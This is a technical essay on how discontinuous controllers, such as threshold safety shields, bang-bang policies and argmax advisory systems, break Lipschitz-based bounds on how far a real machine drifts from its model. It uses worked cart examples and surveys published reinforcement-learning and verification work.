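# Discontinuous controllers and safety overrides in Lipschitz bounds on closed-loop behavior

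## How model error grows under feedback and where the controller enters

A Lipschitz bound on closed-loop behavior limits how far a controlled machine, such as a drone or a car, can stray from its predicted path when the model behind the prediction is slightly wrong. Engineers need such bounds because they usually prove that a controller behaves well on a model, either written by hand or fitted to data, and must then argue that the proof carries over to the machine. That argument nearly always relies on small differences staying small, and it tends to assume that the controller responds to a slightly different situation with a slightly different action. Many controllers instead switch abruptly. A thermostat is on or off, a relay is open or closed, and a safety override takes over when the machine crosses a threshold.

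The *state* of a system is the information that, together with the controller's next move, determines what happens next. For a car on a straight road, it is position and speed. An *action* is the controller's move, such as a throttle setting. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. When the policy picks each action from the current state, and that action affects the next state, the policy and dynamics form a *closed loop*, and the policy works under feedback. In reinforcement learning, where a program finds its policy by trial and error, both rules can involve probabilities. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) defines a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions, and the dynamics as a map from a state and an action to a distribution over next states.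 The problem of model error growing under feedback arises even without randomness.

*Model error* is the distance between the next state the model predicts and the one the real system reaches from the same state under the same action. Suppose it never exceeds a small number ε. After one step, the model and the system are at most ε apart. After two steps they can be further apart, because the second step starts from two different states and the policy may choose a different action in each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this as the compounding-error problem, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next.

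### The error recursion

A function is *Lipschitz* if there is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L times d. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, a standard definition used in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes* (Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, 2015). For example, a straight line of slope 3 has a Lipschitz constant of 3. A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together while their outputs stay apart.

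Write x for the real state and y for the model's state at the same moment, e for the distance between them, F for the real dynamics, G for the model's, and π for the policy that both use. One step later the gap is the size of F(x, π(x)) − G(y, π(y)). Adding and subtracting F(y, π(y)) splits it into two pieces:

[F(x, π(x)) − F(y, π(y))] + [F(y, π(y)) − G(y, π(y))]

The right-hand piece is the model error at the single state y, so it is at most ε. The left-hand piece follows the real dynamics from two different states. If F has the constant L_x in the state and L_u in the action, the difference in states contributes at most L_x·e, and the difference in actions contributes at most L_u times the distance between π(x) and π(y). This is where the controller enters. If the policy has a Lipschitz constant L_π, the two actions differ by at most L_π·e, and so

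e(t+1) ≤ (L_x + L_u·L_π)·e(t) + ε.

We call the factor in parentheses a. For two runs that start together, e(t) ≤ ε·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)), because each step adds a new error of at most ε and each later step multiplies that error by at most a. The sum never exceeds ε/(1 − a) if a is below 1, but grows exponentially if a is above 1.

Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, prove the inequality in this form, with an extra term L_u·ε_π for two runs whose policies differ by up to ε_π. Their policies are sums of a few polynomial and trigonometric terms, so the coefficients directly give an upper bound on L_π. Few policies allow this, and a useful value of L_π is much harder to obtain for a large neural network.

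Take L_x = 1, L_u = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, and let ten steps pass:

| L_π | Factor a | Bound on the gap after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 11.0 | about 2.6 million |

The model is equally accurate in every row of the table, and only the policy changes. A controller with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the inequality gives no finite bound for it.

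L_π enters the bound because the controller chooses actions based on the state. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the same gap for a fixed sequence of actions executed without observing the state. The growth factor is then the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics alone, as in the row for L_π = 0. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes how some methods for learning from demonstrations exploit this by committing to a short sequence of actions between observations of the state.

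Strong feedback can pull the two runs together, and in good controllers it mostly does. The product L_u·L_π covers the worst case, in which the policy pushes them apart. Let the dynamics be x' = x + 0.1u, where x' is the next state and u the action, and let the policy be u = −10x. Every state then goes to zero in one step, and the gap never exceeds the latest model error, 0.001, although the bound in the table is 1.02. The policy u = +10x has the same L_π but doubles the gap at each step. Where possible, it is therefore better to compute the *closed-loop Lipschitz constant* directly, as the constant of the whole map from one state to the next with the policy in place. This constant is not finite either if the policy has a jump where the action affects the next state, because the closed-loop map then jumps too.

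### A shield that switches at a threshold

A *shield*, which control engineers call a safety filter, is a component that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that look unsafe. The task policy it checks is the *nominal policy*, and the replacement action is an *override*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the override comes from a *backup controller*, which is typically simple enough to verify, while the nominal policy may be any neural network.

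A cart moving on a line is a simple example of the problem. Its next position is x' = x + 0.1u, and positions with x ≥ 1 are unsafe. The nominal policy always chooses u = +1. The shield allows this action when x < 0.9 and replaces it with u = −1 when x ≥ 0.9.

Place one cart at 0.900 and another at 0.899. The cart at 0.900 retreats to 0.800, and the cart at 0.899 advances to 0.999. A gap of 0.001 has become 0.199, a ratio of 199. Start them 0.0001 apart and the ratio is 1,999. In general a gap g across the threshold becomes 0.2 − g, and the ratio (0.2 − g)/g has no limit as g shrinks. The threshold is the *switching surface*, here a single point, and the *jump size* is 2, the distance between the actions +1 and −1. (In continuous time two runs can cross a switch moments apart and stay close, but here they take opposite actions for a whole step.)

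A model error can cause this separation as easily as a difference in starting position. Suppose the model and the real cart both start at 0.800, and the cart moves 0.001 less than predicted on the first step. The model is then at 0.900 and the cart at 0.899. One step later they are at 0.800 and 0.999. In this case, reducing the error a thousandfold, to one millionth, would leave nearly the same separation.

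Undisturbed runs that begin within 0.2 of each other still stay within 0.2. Two carts on the same side of the threshold move by the same amount, so their gap doesn't change, and a gap g between carts on opposite sides becomes 0.2 − g. From 0.900 and 0.899, the gap alternates between 0.001 and 0.199. Both carts also stay below the limit of 1, because a cart below 0.9 gains 0.1 and ends below 1, and a cart between 0.9 and 1 moves away from the limit. The positions below 1 are therefore an *invariant set* of the shielded system, meaning that a cart that starts in the set never leaves it.

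If a disturbance can also shift the cart by up to 0.005 at each step, the current shield fails, since a cart at 0.899 can land at 1.004. Moving the threshold to 0.895 restores safety. A cart below 0.895 ends below 0.895 + 0.1 + 0.005 = 1, and one that the shield turns back ends below 0.905. The *safety margin*, the distance held back to absorb error, is 0.005, the maximum disturbance in a single step. It doesn't grow with the number of steps, because the shield reads the true position at every step. If the position sensor can be wrong by up to s, the threshold must drop by a further s.

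A proof on a model can thus carry over to the real system in two senses. *Closeness* means that the real system stays near the trajectory the model predicted, while *safety* means that it stays anywhere in the safe set. The cart stays safe but hardly stays close to its predicted trajectory. The reverse can also happen. With the old threshold of 0.9, a cart at 0.8999 has a predicted next position of 0.9999 but may land at 1.0049, which is unsafe even though it is within 0.005 of the prediction.

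Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa give a rule for using the gap e(t) between two runs to establish safety. Take a function h that is nonnegative exactly on the safe states and has Lipschitz constant L_h. If one run keeps h at or above L_h·e(t), the other keeps it at or above zero. For the cart, h can be the distance to the limit, 1 − x, with L_h = 1. Because the gap can reach about 0.2, the predicted run would have to stop at 0.8, which gives up about forty times as much room as moving the threshold by 0.005. Replacing L_π·e in the recursion with 2, the largest possible difference between two actions, makes the bound finite but doesn't help much. The bound still grows by 0.201 per step and reaches 2.01 after ten steps, which is ten times the width of the band in which the cart moves.

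The direct route to safety places no demand on the nominal policy, which can be arbitrarily erratic. Goodall and Belardinelli make this explicit by basing their proof on the backup controller, its invariant set and the uncertainty of the learned dynamics. However, the direct route cannot predict performance. In the run where the model and cart both start at 0.800, the model settles into an average position of 0.85, while the real cart, after its one small error, settles into an average of 0.949. Forecasts of fuel use or arrival times based on the model would therefore be wrong, and only a perfect model would remove the error.

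### What published bounds require of the policy

Published transfer bounds limit how far behavior on the real system can depart from behavior on the model. Most guarantee some form of closeness, so nearly all published bounds include a smoothness condition, though not always on the policy itself.

Where dynamics or policies are random, the condition needs a distance between probability distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If one cart lands at exactly 0.500 and another at exactly 0.501, the Wasserstein distance between their landing points is 0.001, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because "lands at 0.500" is certain for one cart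 and impossible for the other. Pirotta and colleagues choose Wasserstein distance because systems with deterministic transitions can be Lipschitz in it but never in total variation. However, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, use total variation to obtain a transfer bound with no continuity condition on the policy.

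The simplest condition is that the policy be Lipschitz. Pirotta and colleagues require the Wasserstein distance between the action distributions at any two states to be at most L_π times the distance between the states. For a deterministic policy, the Wasserstein distance is just the distance between the two actions. The threshold shield fails this condition because its actions on either side of the threshold differ by 2, however close the states are. Pirotta and colleagues also require γ·L_P·(1 + L_π) < 1, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay, and L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in state and action jointly. The expression L_P·(1 + L_π) is the recursion's factor with L_P replacing both L_x and L_u. This requirement is severe. The cart's dynamics have L_P = 1, so even a policy with L_π = 1 needs a discount factor below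 0.5, while values close to 1 are common in practice. Pirotta and colleagues used these conditions to choose step sizes for a learning algorithm. They compare the returns of two policies on one system, so their work is more a precursor of today's transfer bounds than an example of one.

Six years later, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) made the condition part of the training in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*. They fit a policy to an expert's states and actions, with the policy's Lipschitz constant capped at α. They assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz in state and action, that the expert policy is optimal and Lipschitz, and that some Lipschitz feedback brings the system to rest exponentially fast. If the fitted policy stays within ε of the expert's and the sensors are wrong by at most ζ, the gap between the two policies' trajectories follows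 the same kind of recursion. Each step adds an error of L_u·(αζ + ε), and the growth factor is the closed-loop Lipschitz constant under the expert. Here ε is an error in the policy, and both trajectories run on the same system.

The cap α multiplies only the sensor error in that bound, so with perfect sensors the argument would still hold for a fitted policy with small jumps. A policy that stays within ε of a continuous expert can jump by at most 2ε, and a shield that replaces full speed ahead with full reverse makes a far larger jump.

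Keeping the Lipschitz constant small can also hurt performance, as Al Makdah and colleagues found with a simulated vehicle that had to follow a reference path. The expert's policy had a constant of 0.51. With the cap at 1, the program recovered the expert's policy exactly. With the cap at 0.1, the learned policy tracked the path poorly, but its performance barely changed when they added measurement errors of up to 0.5, whereas the expert and the looser policy both got worse. They found the same tradeoff with a simulated wheeled robot, using an expert constant of 16.65 and caps of 50 and 0.5.

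Recent work on learned controllers has kept the assumption. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), also on learning from demonstrations, assumes a Lipschitz expert and continuously differentiable policies, which rules out any jump. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), on moving a driving policy from simulator to road, assumes a Lipschitz policy on the ground that neural networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions are Lipschitz. This is true of the network, but a threshold shield between the network and the wheels makes the controller discontinuous, and a bound on the car's behavior has to use the controller with the shield included. The argument also shows only that a finite Lipschitz constant exists, and L_π is finite even in the bottom row of the table.

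A different family of bounds puts the condition on the value function, the expected sum of discounted rewards from a given state onward. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, study models that predict rewards and next states in a compressed, learned state space. They call a policy "Lipschitz-valued" if its value function is Lipschitz, which is easy to misread as a condition on the policy. For such a policy, the values on model and real system differ by at most

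(reward error + γ·K·transition error) / (1 − γ),

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the value function on the model, and the two errors are the largest over all states and actions, the transition error in Wasserstein distance. If the model's rewards are Lipschitz and the constant of its transitions is below 1/γ, three kinds of policy qualify: the model's optimal policy, any policy that ignores the state, and any policy whose closed-loop rewards are Lipschitz and whose closed-loop constant is below 1/γ. Gelada and colleagues themselves describe the condition on transitions as relatively strong, and note that it becomes unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

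Optimal policies often jump, but under these assumptions their values don't, because the two actions are equally good where an optimal policy switches between them. A shield switches actions according to a safety rule, whether or not they are equally good. If the cart's reward equals its position and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of the shielded policy is about 9.5 just below the threshold of 0.9 and about 8.5 at the threshold. The shielded policy is therefore not Lipschitz-valued, and the DeepMDP bound doesn't apply to it. Adding the safety limit to the reward as a fixed penalty might make the shield's choice optimal, but the reward would then be discontinuous, with a jump at 1.

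Recent papers use this form of the condition. *PolySim* (2025), on training humanoid robots in a mixture of simulators, uses the Lipschitz constant of the value function to bound the gap between simulation and reality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) goes further by requiring the expected value of the next state to be Lipschitz, with the same constant, for every policy under consideration. It calls this assumption standard, but the assumption would fail if those policies included even one shielded policy like the cart's.

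Delgrange and colleagues add a different kind of restriction to work on DeepMDPs. Each update may change the probability of any action only by a limited factor, which is meant to keep the policy out of regions where the model has little training data. Because the restriction compares the old and new policies at the same state, it allows the policy to jump between neighboring states, but it rules out an override that cuts the probability of an action the old policy could take to zero.

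The direct route to safety depends on the one-step error itself, which one can bound without knowing the policy. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) constructs functions that bound the difference between simulator and real system for every state and input, at a stated level of confidence. It assumes that the dynamics and the bounding function are Lipschitz. Such a bound could supply the cart's 0.005 and would hold whichever action the shield chose.

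## Bang-bang control of a double integrator

In the threshold example, a small gap grew because each cart held its action for a whole step. If a controller can change its action at any instant, the action may jump by just as much and neighboring runs may still stay close together. The standard example is a cart on a frictionless track that has to reach position x = 0 and stop there as quickly as possible. Its state is its position x and velocity v, and its action u is an acceleration between −1 and +1. Engineers call this system a *double integrator* because integrating the acceleration over time gives the velocity, and integrating the velocity gives the position. Distances below are in meters and times in seconds.

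### Why the fastest policy uses only full force

Suppose the cart is at rest at a distance d from the target. After t seconds its speed is at most t, and to stop at time T, its speed also can't exceed T − t. Plotted against time, these two limits form a triangle with area T²/4, which is the farthest the cart can travel in time T. The trip therefore takes at least 2√d. The cart achieves this minimum only by using full force toward the target for the first half of the time and full force away from it for the second half, because with any weaker force its speed would fall below the limits for part of the trip and it would cover less distance.

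A cart that is already moving needs a more general argument, Pontryagin's maximum principle, which is a condition that every optimal control must satisfy. It gives each state variable a weight that measures how much a small increase in that variable would help. At each moment the best action maximizes an expression in which u appears only as p₂·u, where p₂ is the weight on velocity, so u = +1 when p₂ is positive and u = −1 when it is negative. For the double integrator, p₂ changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If p₂ stayed at zero, the principle would not determine the action, but *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) notes that this cannot happen in a linear system with fixed dynamics that the controller can steer to any state. The fastest policy is therefore *bang-bang*, meaning that it uses only the two extreme actions,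 and here it switches between them at most once.

The location of the switch follows from two conserved quantities. Under u = −1, x + v²/2 is constant because its derivative is v + v·(−1) = 0. Under u = +1, x − v²/2 is constant for the same reason. Both quantities are zero at the target, so the one conserved on the last stretch must be zero throughout that stretch. A cart moving left therefore brakes along the curve x = v²/2, and a cart moving right brakes along x = −v²/2. The two branches meet at the target and form the *switching curve*, x = −v|v|/2. The policy is −1 to the right of the curve and +1 to the left, so the jump size is 2 all along it.

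### A continuous arrival time with an infinite slope

A cart that starts to the right of the curve accelerates leftward until it meets the lower branch, the one with v < 0. Since x + v²/2 keeps its starting value, which we can call c, the cart meets the branch at velocity −√c. Getting there takes v + √c and braking takes another √c, so the minimum time is

T = v + 2√(x + v²/2).

By symmetry, T = −v + 2√(v²/2 − x) to the left of the curve. The two formulas agree on the curve, so the minimum time is continuous.

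Three carts start with velocity 1. The first starts at x = −1/2, on the upper branch, and full braking brings it to rest at the target after 1 second. The second starts 0.0001 further left. The policy gives it +1 instead of −1 for about 0.00005 seconds, until it reaches the curve and brakes. It arrives 0.0001 seconds later than the first. The third starts 0.0001 to the right of the first, brakes at once and comes to rest 0.0001 beyond the target. Returning to the target from rest takes another 2√0.0001 = 0.02 seconds.

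An offset of δ to the right of the upper branch thus delays arrival by 2√δ, and the ratio of delay to offset, 2/√δ, grows without bound as δ shrinks. By symmetry, an offset to the left of the lower branch causes the same delay. Despite this delay, the third cart is never more than 0.0001 from the first in position or 0.01 in velocity. The trajectories depend continuously on the starting state, but their largest difference in velocity is √δ, so no Lipschitz constant describes that dependence near either branch.

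A weaker bound still holds. If two carts have the same velocity and their positions are δ apart, their minimum times differ by at most 2√δ. Reducing the worst delay tenfold therefore requires reducing the offset a hundredfold.

If the cart receives a reward of −1 per second until it arrives, this policy has value −T. The policy is optimal but not Lipschitz-valued in the sense of Gelada and colleagues. Their result for optimal policies assumes a Lipschitz reward, and this reward jumps from −1 to 0 at the target.

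### Carrying a deviation across the switch

If the cart starts off the switching curve, small deviations grow by only a finite factor on the way to the target, and there is a formula for what happens to them at the switch. The *saltation matrix* turns a small deviation just before a switch into the deviation just after it. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, derive it for systems whose state can also jump, such as a robot leg hitting the ground. When only the action jumps, their formula reduces to

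I + (f⁺ − f⁻)nᵀ/(nᵀf⁻).

Here I is the identity matrix, f⁻ and f⁺ are the rates of change of the state before and after the switch, and n is a vector perpendicular to the switching surface.

The derivation compares a reference run that has just reached the surface with a second run that differs from it by δ. The second run reaches the surface later by −nᵀδ/(nᵀf⁻), the remaining distance divided by the speed of approach. (A negative value means it arrived earlier.) During that short time, the second run still moves according to f⁻ while the reference already moves according to f⁺. Multiplying the time by f⁻ − f⁺ gives the extra deviation, and adding δ gives the formula.

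On the lower branch of the cart's switching curve, f⁻ = (v, −1), f⁺ = (v, +1) and n = (1, −v). Then nᵀf⁻ = 2v and f⁺ − f⁻ = (0, 2), and the matrix is

[[1, 0], [1/v, 0]].

The switch turns a deviation of (δx, δv) into (δx, δx/v). The original velocity error δv drops out, and the remaining deviation points along the switching curve, because both carts now brake along the same path and differ only in how far along it they are. For example, suppose the reference cart switches at x = 1/2 with v = −1, and a second cart is at the same position with v = −0.999. The second cart starts braking about 0.0005 seconds later, and at that moment the two carts have the same position and velocity, up to terms of order 0.001².

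This depends on the switch responding to the state. Kong and colleagues show that when a clock triggers the switch, its timing does not vary between runs, and the saltation matrix is the identity if only the action jumps. With a clock-triggered switch, the slower cart would keep its error, and when braking ended one second later it would be 0.001 from the target and still moving at 0.001.

Multiplying the saltation matrix by the linearized dynamics before and after the switch gives the effect of a deviation over a whole run. The cart takes 2 seconds to reach the target from rest at x = 1. If it starts 0.001 farther away, the matrix product gives a velocity of −0.001 at the target after 2 seconds, and the cart needs another 0.001 seconds to stop. The formula for T gives the same delay. The product is a local closed-loop Lipschitz constant in matrix form, and it is finite even though L_π in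 the error recursion is infinite. It holds only for deviations small enough that every neighboring run crosses the same surfaces in the same order.

Kong and colleagues require a differentiable surface and a trajectory that meets it at an angle. If the trajectory only grazes the surface, nᵀf⁻ is zero and the formula divides by zero. Some neighboring runs then cross the surface and others miss it, so no single matrix can describe them all. Grazing also causes the infinite slope in T. The upper branch is a path of the cart under u = −1, so a cart just to its right runs alongside it without crossing. That cart next meets the curve close to the target, where 1/v is large. For the third cart above, v is −0.01 at the switch, and the matrix multiplies an error in position by 100.

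### When the real force differs from the model

The saltation matrix compares two runs of the same system, but a transfer bound must compare a model with a real system. Suppose the cart starts on the lower branch at x = 1/2 and v = −1, where the model predicts arrival after 1 second. Suppose also that the real system uses the same policy, but its motor is 1 percent weaker than the model assumes.

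The cart brakes too gently, leaves the curve and stops about 0.005 beyond the target. It turns around, meets the upper branch and again brakes too gently. Each approach is about 7 percent as fast as the one before, and the cart comes to rest after about 1.16 seconds and infinitely many switches. A 1 percent error thus causes a 16 percent delay. The delay scales roughly with the square root of the error, so reducing the error a hundredfold still leaves a delay of about 1.4 percent.

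If the motor is 1 percent too strong, braking at +1.01 pushes the cart off the curve to the right, where the policy applies full force to the left and pushes it straight back. The policy drives the cart toward the curve from both sides, so the cart *slides* along the curve while the action alternates ever faster between its extremes. No ordinary solution of the equations of motion does this. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, a tutorial by Cortés (2009), illustrates the difficulty with a point on a line that moves left at speed 1 when x > 0 and right at speed 1 when x ≤ 0. From x = 0 the point must move right, but as soon as it has moved, it must move left, so no continuously differentiable path satisfies both rules.

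A *Filippov solution* resolves the contradiction by letting the system move in any weighted average of the directions it takes immediately around a point. In Cortés's example, an equal mixture of left and right gives a speed of zero, so the point stays still. The cart with the stronger motor stays on the curve by braking fully 99.5 percent of the time and applying full force the other way for the rest. Its average acceleration is exactly 1, as the model predicted, so it follows the predicted trajectory and arrives on time. The cart with the weaker motor overshoots. A real controller can't alternate infinitely fast, so it switches rapidly instead, which is the chattering that engineers try to avoid.

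The saltation formula still returns a finite matrix when sliding begins, but the matrix is wrong because the formula assumes that the cart moves away under f⁺. Replacing f⁺ with the sliding direction (v, 1) gives the correct matrix, which is again [[1, 0], [1/v, 0]].

*Timescale Limits of Linear-Threshold Networks* (2026) states that Filippov solutions exist if the vector field is measurable and locally essentially bounded. These are mild conditions, and a bang-bang controller on this cart satisfies them. The same paper notes that solutions are generally not unique. If the vector field points away from a surface on both sides, a system that starts on the surface can leave on either side. Cortés calls a property *strong* if it holds for every solution from a given start and *weak* if it holds for at least one. A safety guarantee has to be strong because the model does not determine which solution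 the machine will follow.

### Learned policies that use only full force

Bang-bang control can also emerge in reinforcement learning without being designed in. Researchers had often noticed that trained policies preferred actions at the ends of the allowed range, and Seyde and colleagues tested how much the actions in between mattered. They replaced the Gaussian distribution from which a standard continuous-control policy draws its actions with a Bernoulli distribution, which allows only the minimum or maximum in each action dimension. They trained these policies with four learning algorithms on eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The tasks were two versions of balancing a pole on a cart, a spinning task for a robotic finger, and walking or running tasks for a cheetah, a dog, a humanoid, a quadruped and a two-legged walker.

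The paper reports learning curves instead of a table of final scores. The restricted policies mostly matched the standard ones. They did worse where the task penalized large actions, as in one version of the pole task, because a policy that cannot take small actions incurs the penalty even while it holds the pole upright. They also did worse on the pole tasks with the SAC algorithm and on the finger task with DreamerV2. The standard policies had also drifted to extreme actions on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks.

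Extreme actions also help a program explore, so the good scores could have come from better exploration during training. Seyde and colleagues therefore trained policies restricted to extreme actions to imitate standard policies that were already trained. These imitators performed about as well as unrestricted imitators on every task except the humanoid, so exploration doesn't fully explain the scores. The maximum principle also helps explain them. If the reward doesn't penalize actions, full force is optimal for the same reason as on the double integrator. A penalty proportional to |u| adds zero as a third action, while a penalty proportional to u² generally makes the best policy smooth.

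The robustness results are the most relevant to transfer. When trained policies were tested with delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings and a lower control frequency, the two kinds of policy lost similar amounts of performance. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's inertia smooths out the jumps, as it does for the cart. They ran all of these tests in simulation, with four training runs per result, and they warn that abrupt switching can damage real machines.

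### What smoothing costs

A Lipschitz policy would restore the recursion's finite bound. But if it keeps the cart at rest at the target, the cart can never get there in finite time, however the policy is trained. The closed loop's rate of change is at most (1 + L_π) times the distance to the target in position and velocity combined, so that distance shrinks no faster than e^(−(1+L_π)t). With L_π = 1, a cart that starts from rest at x = 1 needs at least 3.45 seconds to come within 0.001 of the target, whereas the bang-bang policy brings it to rest exactly at the target in 2 seconds. With L_π = 10, this lower limit falls to 0.63 seconds, which is less than the bang-bang policy takes, but the growth factor in the recursion is correspondingly larger.

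Most recent work smooths a policy by adding a penalty to its training objective. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) compares four such penalties. CAPS penalizes differences between actions at successive moments and at randomly perturbed states. L2C2 compares actions only within a neighborhood as large as the latest change of state, and Grad-CAPS penalizes changes in the rate at which the action changes. ASAP, the method the paper introduces, combines Grad-CAPS with a penalty on the difference between each action and the one predicted from the preceding state. The table gives results for the learning algorithm PPO on three simulated walking and hopping robots. A lower oscillation score means smoother actions.

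| Penalty | Hopper: return | Hopper: oscillation | Walker: return | Ant: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2902 | 1.709 | 2654 | 1434 |
| CAPS | 2362 | 0.281 | 2179 | 2185 |
| L2C2 | 2345 | 1.344 | 2014 | 1393 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2737 | 0.193 | 1967 | 2419 |
| ASAP | 2691 | 0.179 | 3128 | 2574 |

Every penalty lowered the return on Hopper, by between 6 and 19 percent. Kwak and Hwang attribute ASAP's lower return to excessive smoothing in states that need rapid changes of action, which is where a bang-bang policy would switch. On Ant, three of the four penalties raised the return substantially, so smoothing can also help a program learn. But the standard deviations are around 1,000 on Hopper and Walker, so a difference of a few hundred on one task is weak evidence either way. With SAC, ASAP barely lowered the return, if at all, on the six tasks they tried.

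None of these penalties certifies a value of L_π, because they act only on the states visited in training, while a Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all states. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, find a related fault in the original L2C2, which averages its penalty over a batch of states and so smooths the sharpest changes too little. Their redesign gives the worst states more weight and replaces a measure of policy difference that stopped responding when the difference was large. On Ant, the original penalty barely affected smoothness at any strength they tried. Strengthening the new one made the robot's actions steadily smoother but lowered the return, because the task rewards speed.

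Kobayashi and Yamanaka also tested the redesigned penalty on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. After full training, the smoothed policy's error in following velocity commands was not significantly different from an unsmoothed policy's, and it used less energy. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell with the unsmoothed policy but stayed up with the smoothed one. They showed this comparison on video and did not report a failure rate.

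The right penalty weight is hard to choose in advance. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) calls this a longstanding problem, since the weight trades smoothness against accuracy. The paper's method penalizes changes in the action over time instead of the Lipschitz constant, partly because estimating that constant during flight takes too much computation.

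He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, set an explicit cap on the policy's sensitivity, though they too enforce it through a penalty. In simulated walking with a Unitree G1 humanoid, a cap of 2 reduced average energy use from 7.58 to 5.09 joules and made the actions less jittery, with similar scores for following commands. The energy figures vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10.74 and 4.76. They report that 2 was already close to the lowest workable cap and that lower values made the robot unstable. A designer would therefore have had little room to reduce L_π further on this robot to tighten a transfer bound.

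## Discrete actions: aircraft advisories and shields computed on a grid

Some controllers cannot be smoothed because they choose from a short list of actions. A collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for example, may advise only a left turn, a right turn or no turn. Such a controller usually computes a score for each action in the current state and applies the action with the highest score, a rule called *argmax*. The scores can be Lipschitz, as when a neural network with standard activation functions computes them. Within a region where the same action has the highest score, the controller's output is constant, so L_π is zero. At the border where two scores tie, the action jumps, so no L_π exists for a set of states that spans the border.

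### How far a decision holds

Suppose each score has Lipschitz constant L and the best action's score exceeds the runner-up's by m. If the state moves by a distance d, the leading score falls by at most L·d and any other score rises by at most L·d, so the lead is still at least m − 2L·d. The choice therefore can't change within a distance of m/(2L).

The threshold shield on the cart fits this form if the action +1 has the score 0.9 − x, the action −1 has the score x − 0.9, and −1 wins ties. At x = 0.8 the lead is 0.2 and L is 1, so the choice is certain within 0.1, the exact distance to the threshold. Adding 10x to both scores leaves the policy unchanged but raises the larger of the two constants to 11, which reduces the certified distance to about 0.009. Bounding the differences between scores is therefore better, because any term the scores share cancels out. If the difference between the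 leading score and each other score has the constant K, the choice holds within m/K. Aircraft advisories probably have such a shared term, since a nearby intruder worsens the score of every option.

The certificate also makes the error recursion valid for some runs. As long as the gap between the model and the real system is smaller than the certified distance at the model's state, both take the same action, and each step multiplies the gap by at most L_x and adds at most the model error. With L_x = 1 and a model error of 0.001, the gap after t steps is at most 0.001t, so a lead above 0.002·t·L at each step ensures that the actions match. The run can switch actions any number of times if it crosses borders without landing close to them. Once it lands closer to a border than the gap, the certificate no longer guarantees matching actions, and this is harder to avoid in longer runs.

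### Following every advisory that a cell allows

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu has five advisories: clear of conflict, which requires no turn, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Its designers computed scores for the advisories by dynamic programming and stored them in a large table. A later proposal used neural networks to compress the table by a factor of 1,000. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes an early version with 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The previous advisory is therefore part of the state, and changing the current advisory also changes which network is used one second later.

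Most work on verifying these networks has checked single outputs, for example that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. An unsafe system can still satisfy such a property, because a collision depends on the aircraft's path over a series of advisories.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) verified the closed loop in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. It uses 40 small networks and has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu. They fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the aircraft carrying the system and 185 for the intruder.

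The method divides the state space into small cells. For each cell, the verification tool ReluVal finds every advisory that the network gives anywhere in it. The method then assumes that the network could give any of these advisories at any point in the cell. For each advisory, it computes a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in a second later, and marks all the cells that this region touches. It repeats this step from the marked cells until it either marks a cell containing a near mid-air collision (a horizontal separation below 500 feet once vertical separation is lost) or the set of marked cells stops changing. If the set stops changing without including a near collision, it is invariant and the system is safe for all time.

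When a decision border crosses a cell, the cell has at least two advisories, and the algorithm follows each of them. It checks that every resulting branch stays clear of the intruder, so it doesn't need to bound the distance between branches, which may end up far apart. The method can raise false alarms. Take the undisturbed cart with its threshold at 0.9 and a cell from 0.89 to 0.91. The algorithm lets the whole cell advance, so it moves a cart at 0.905 to 1.005, although the real shield would turn that cart back. Splitting the cell at 0.9 removes the false alarm.

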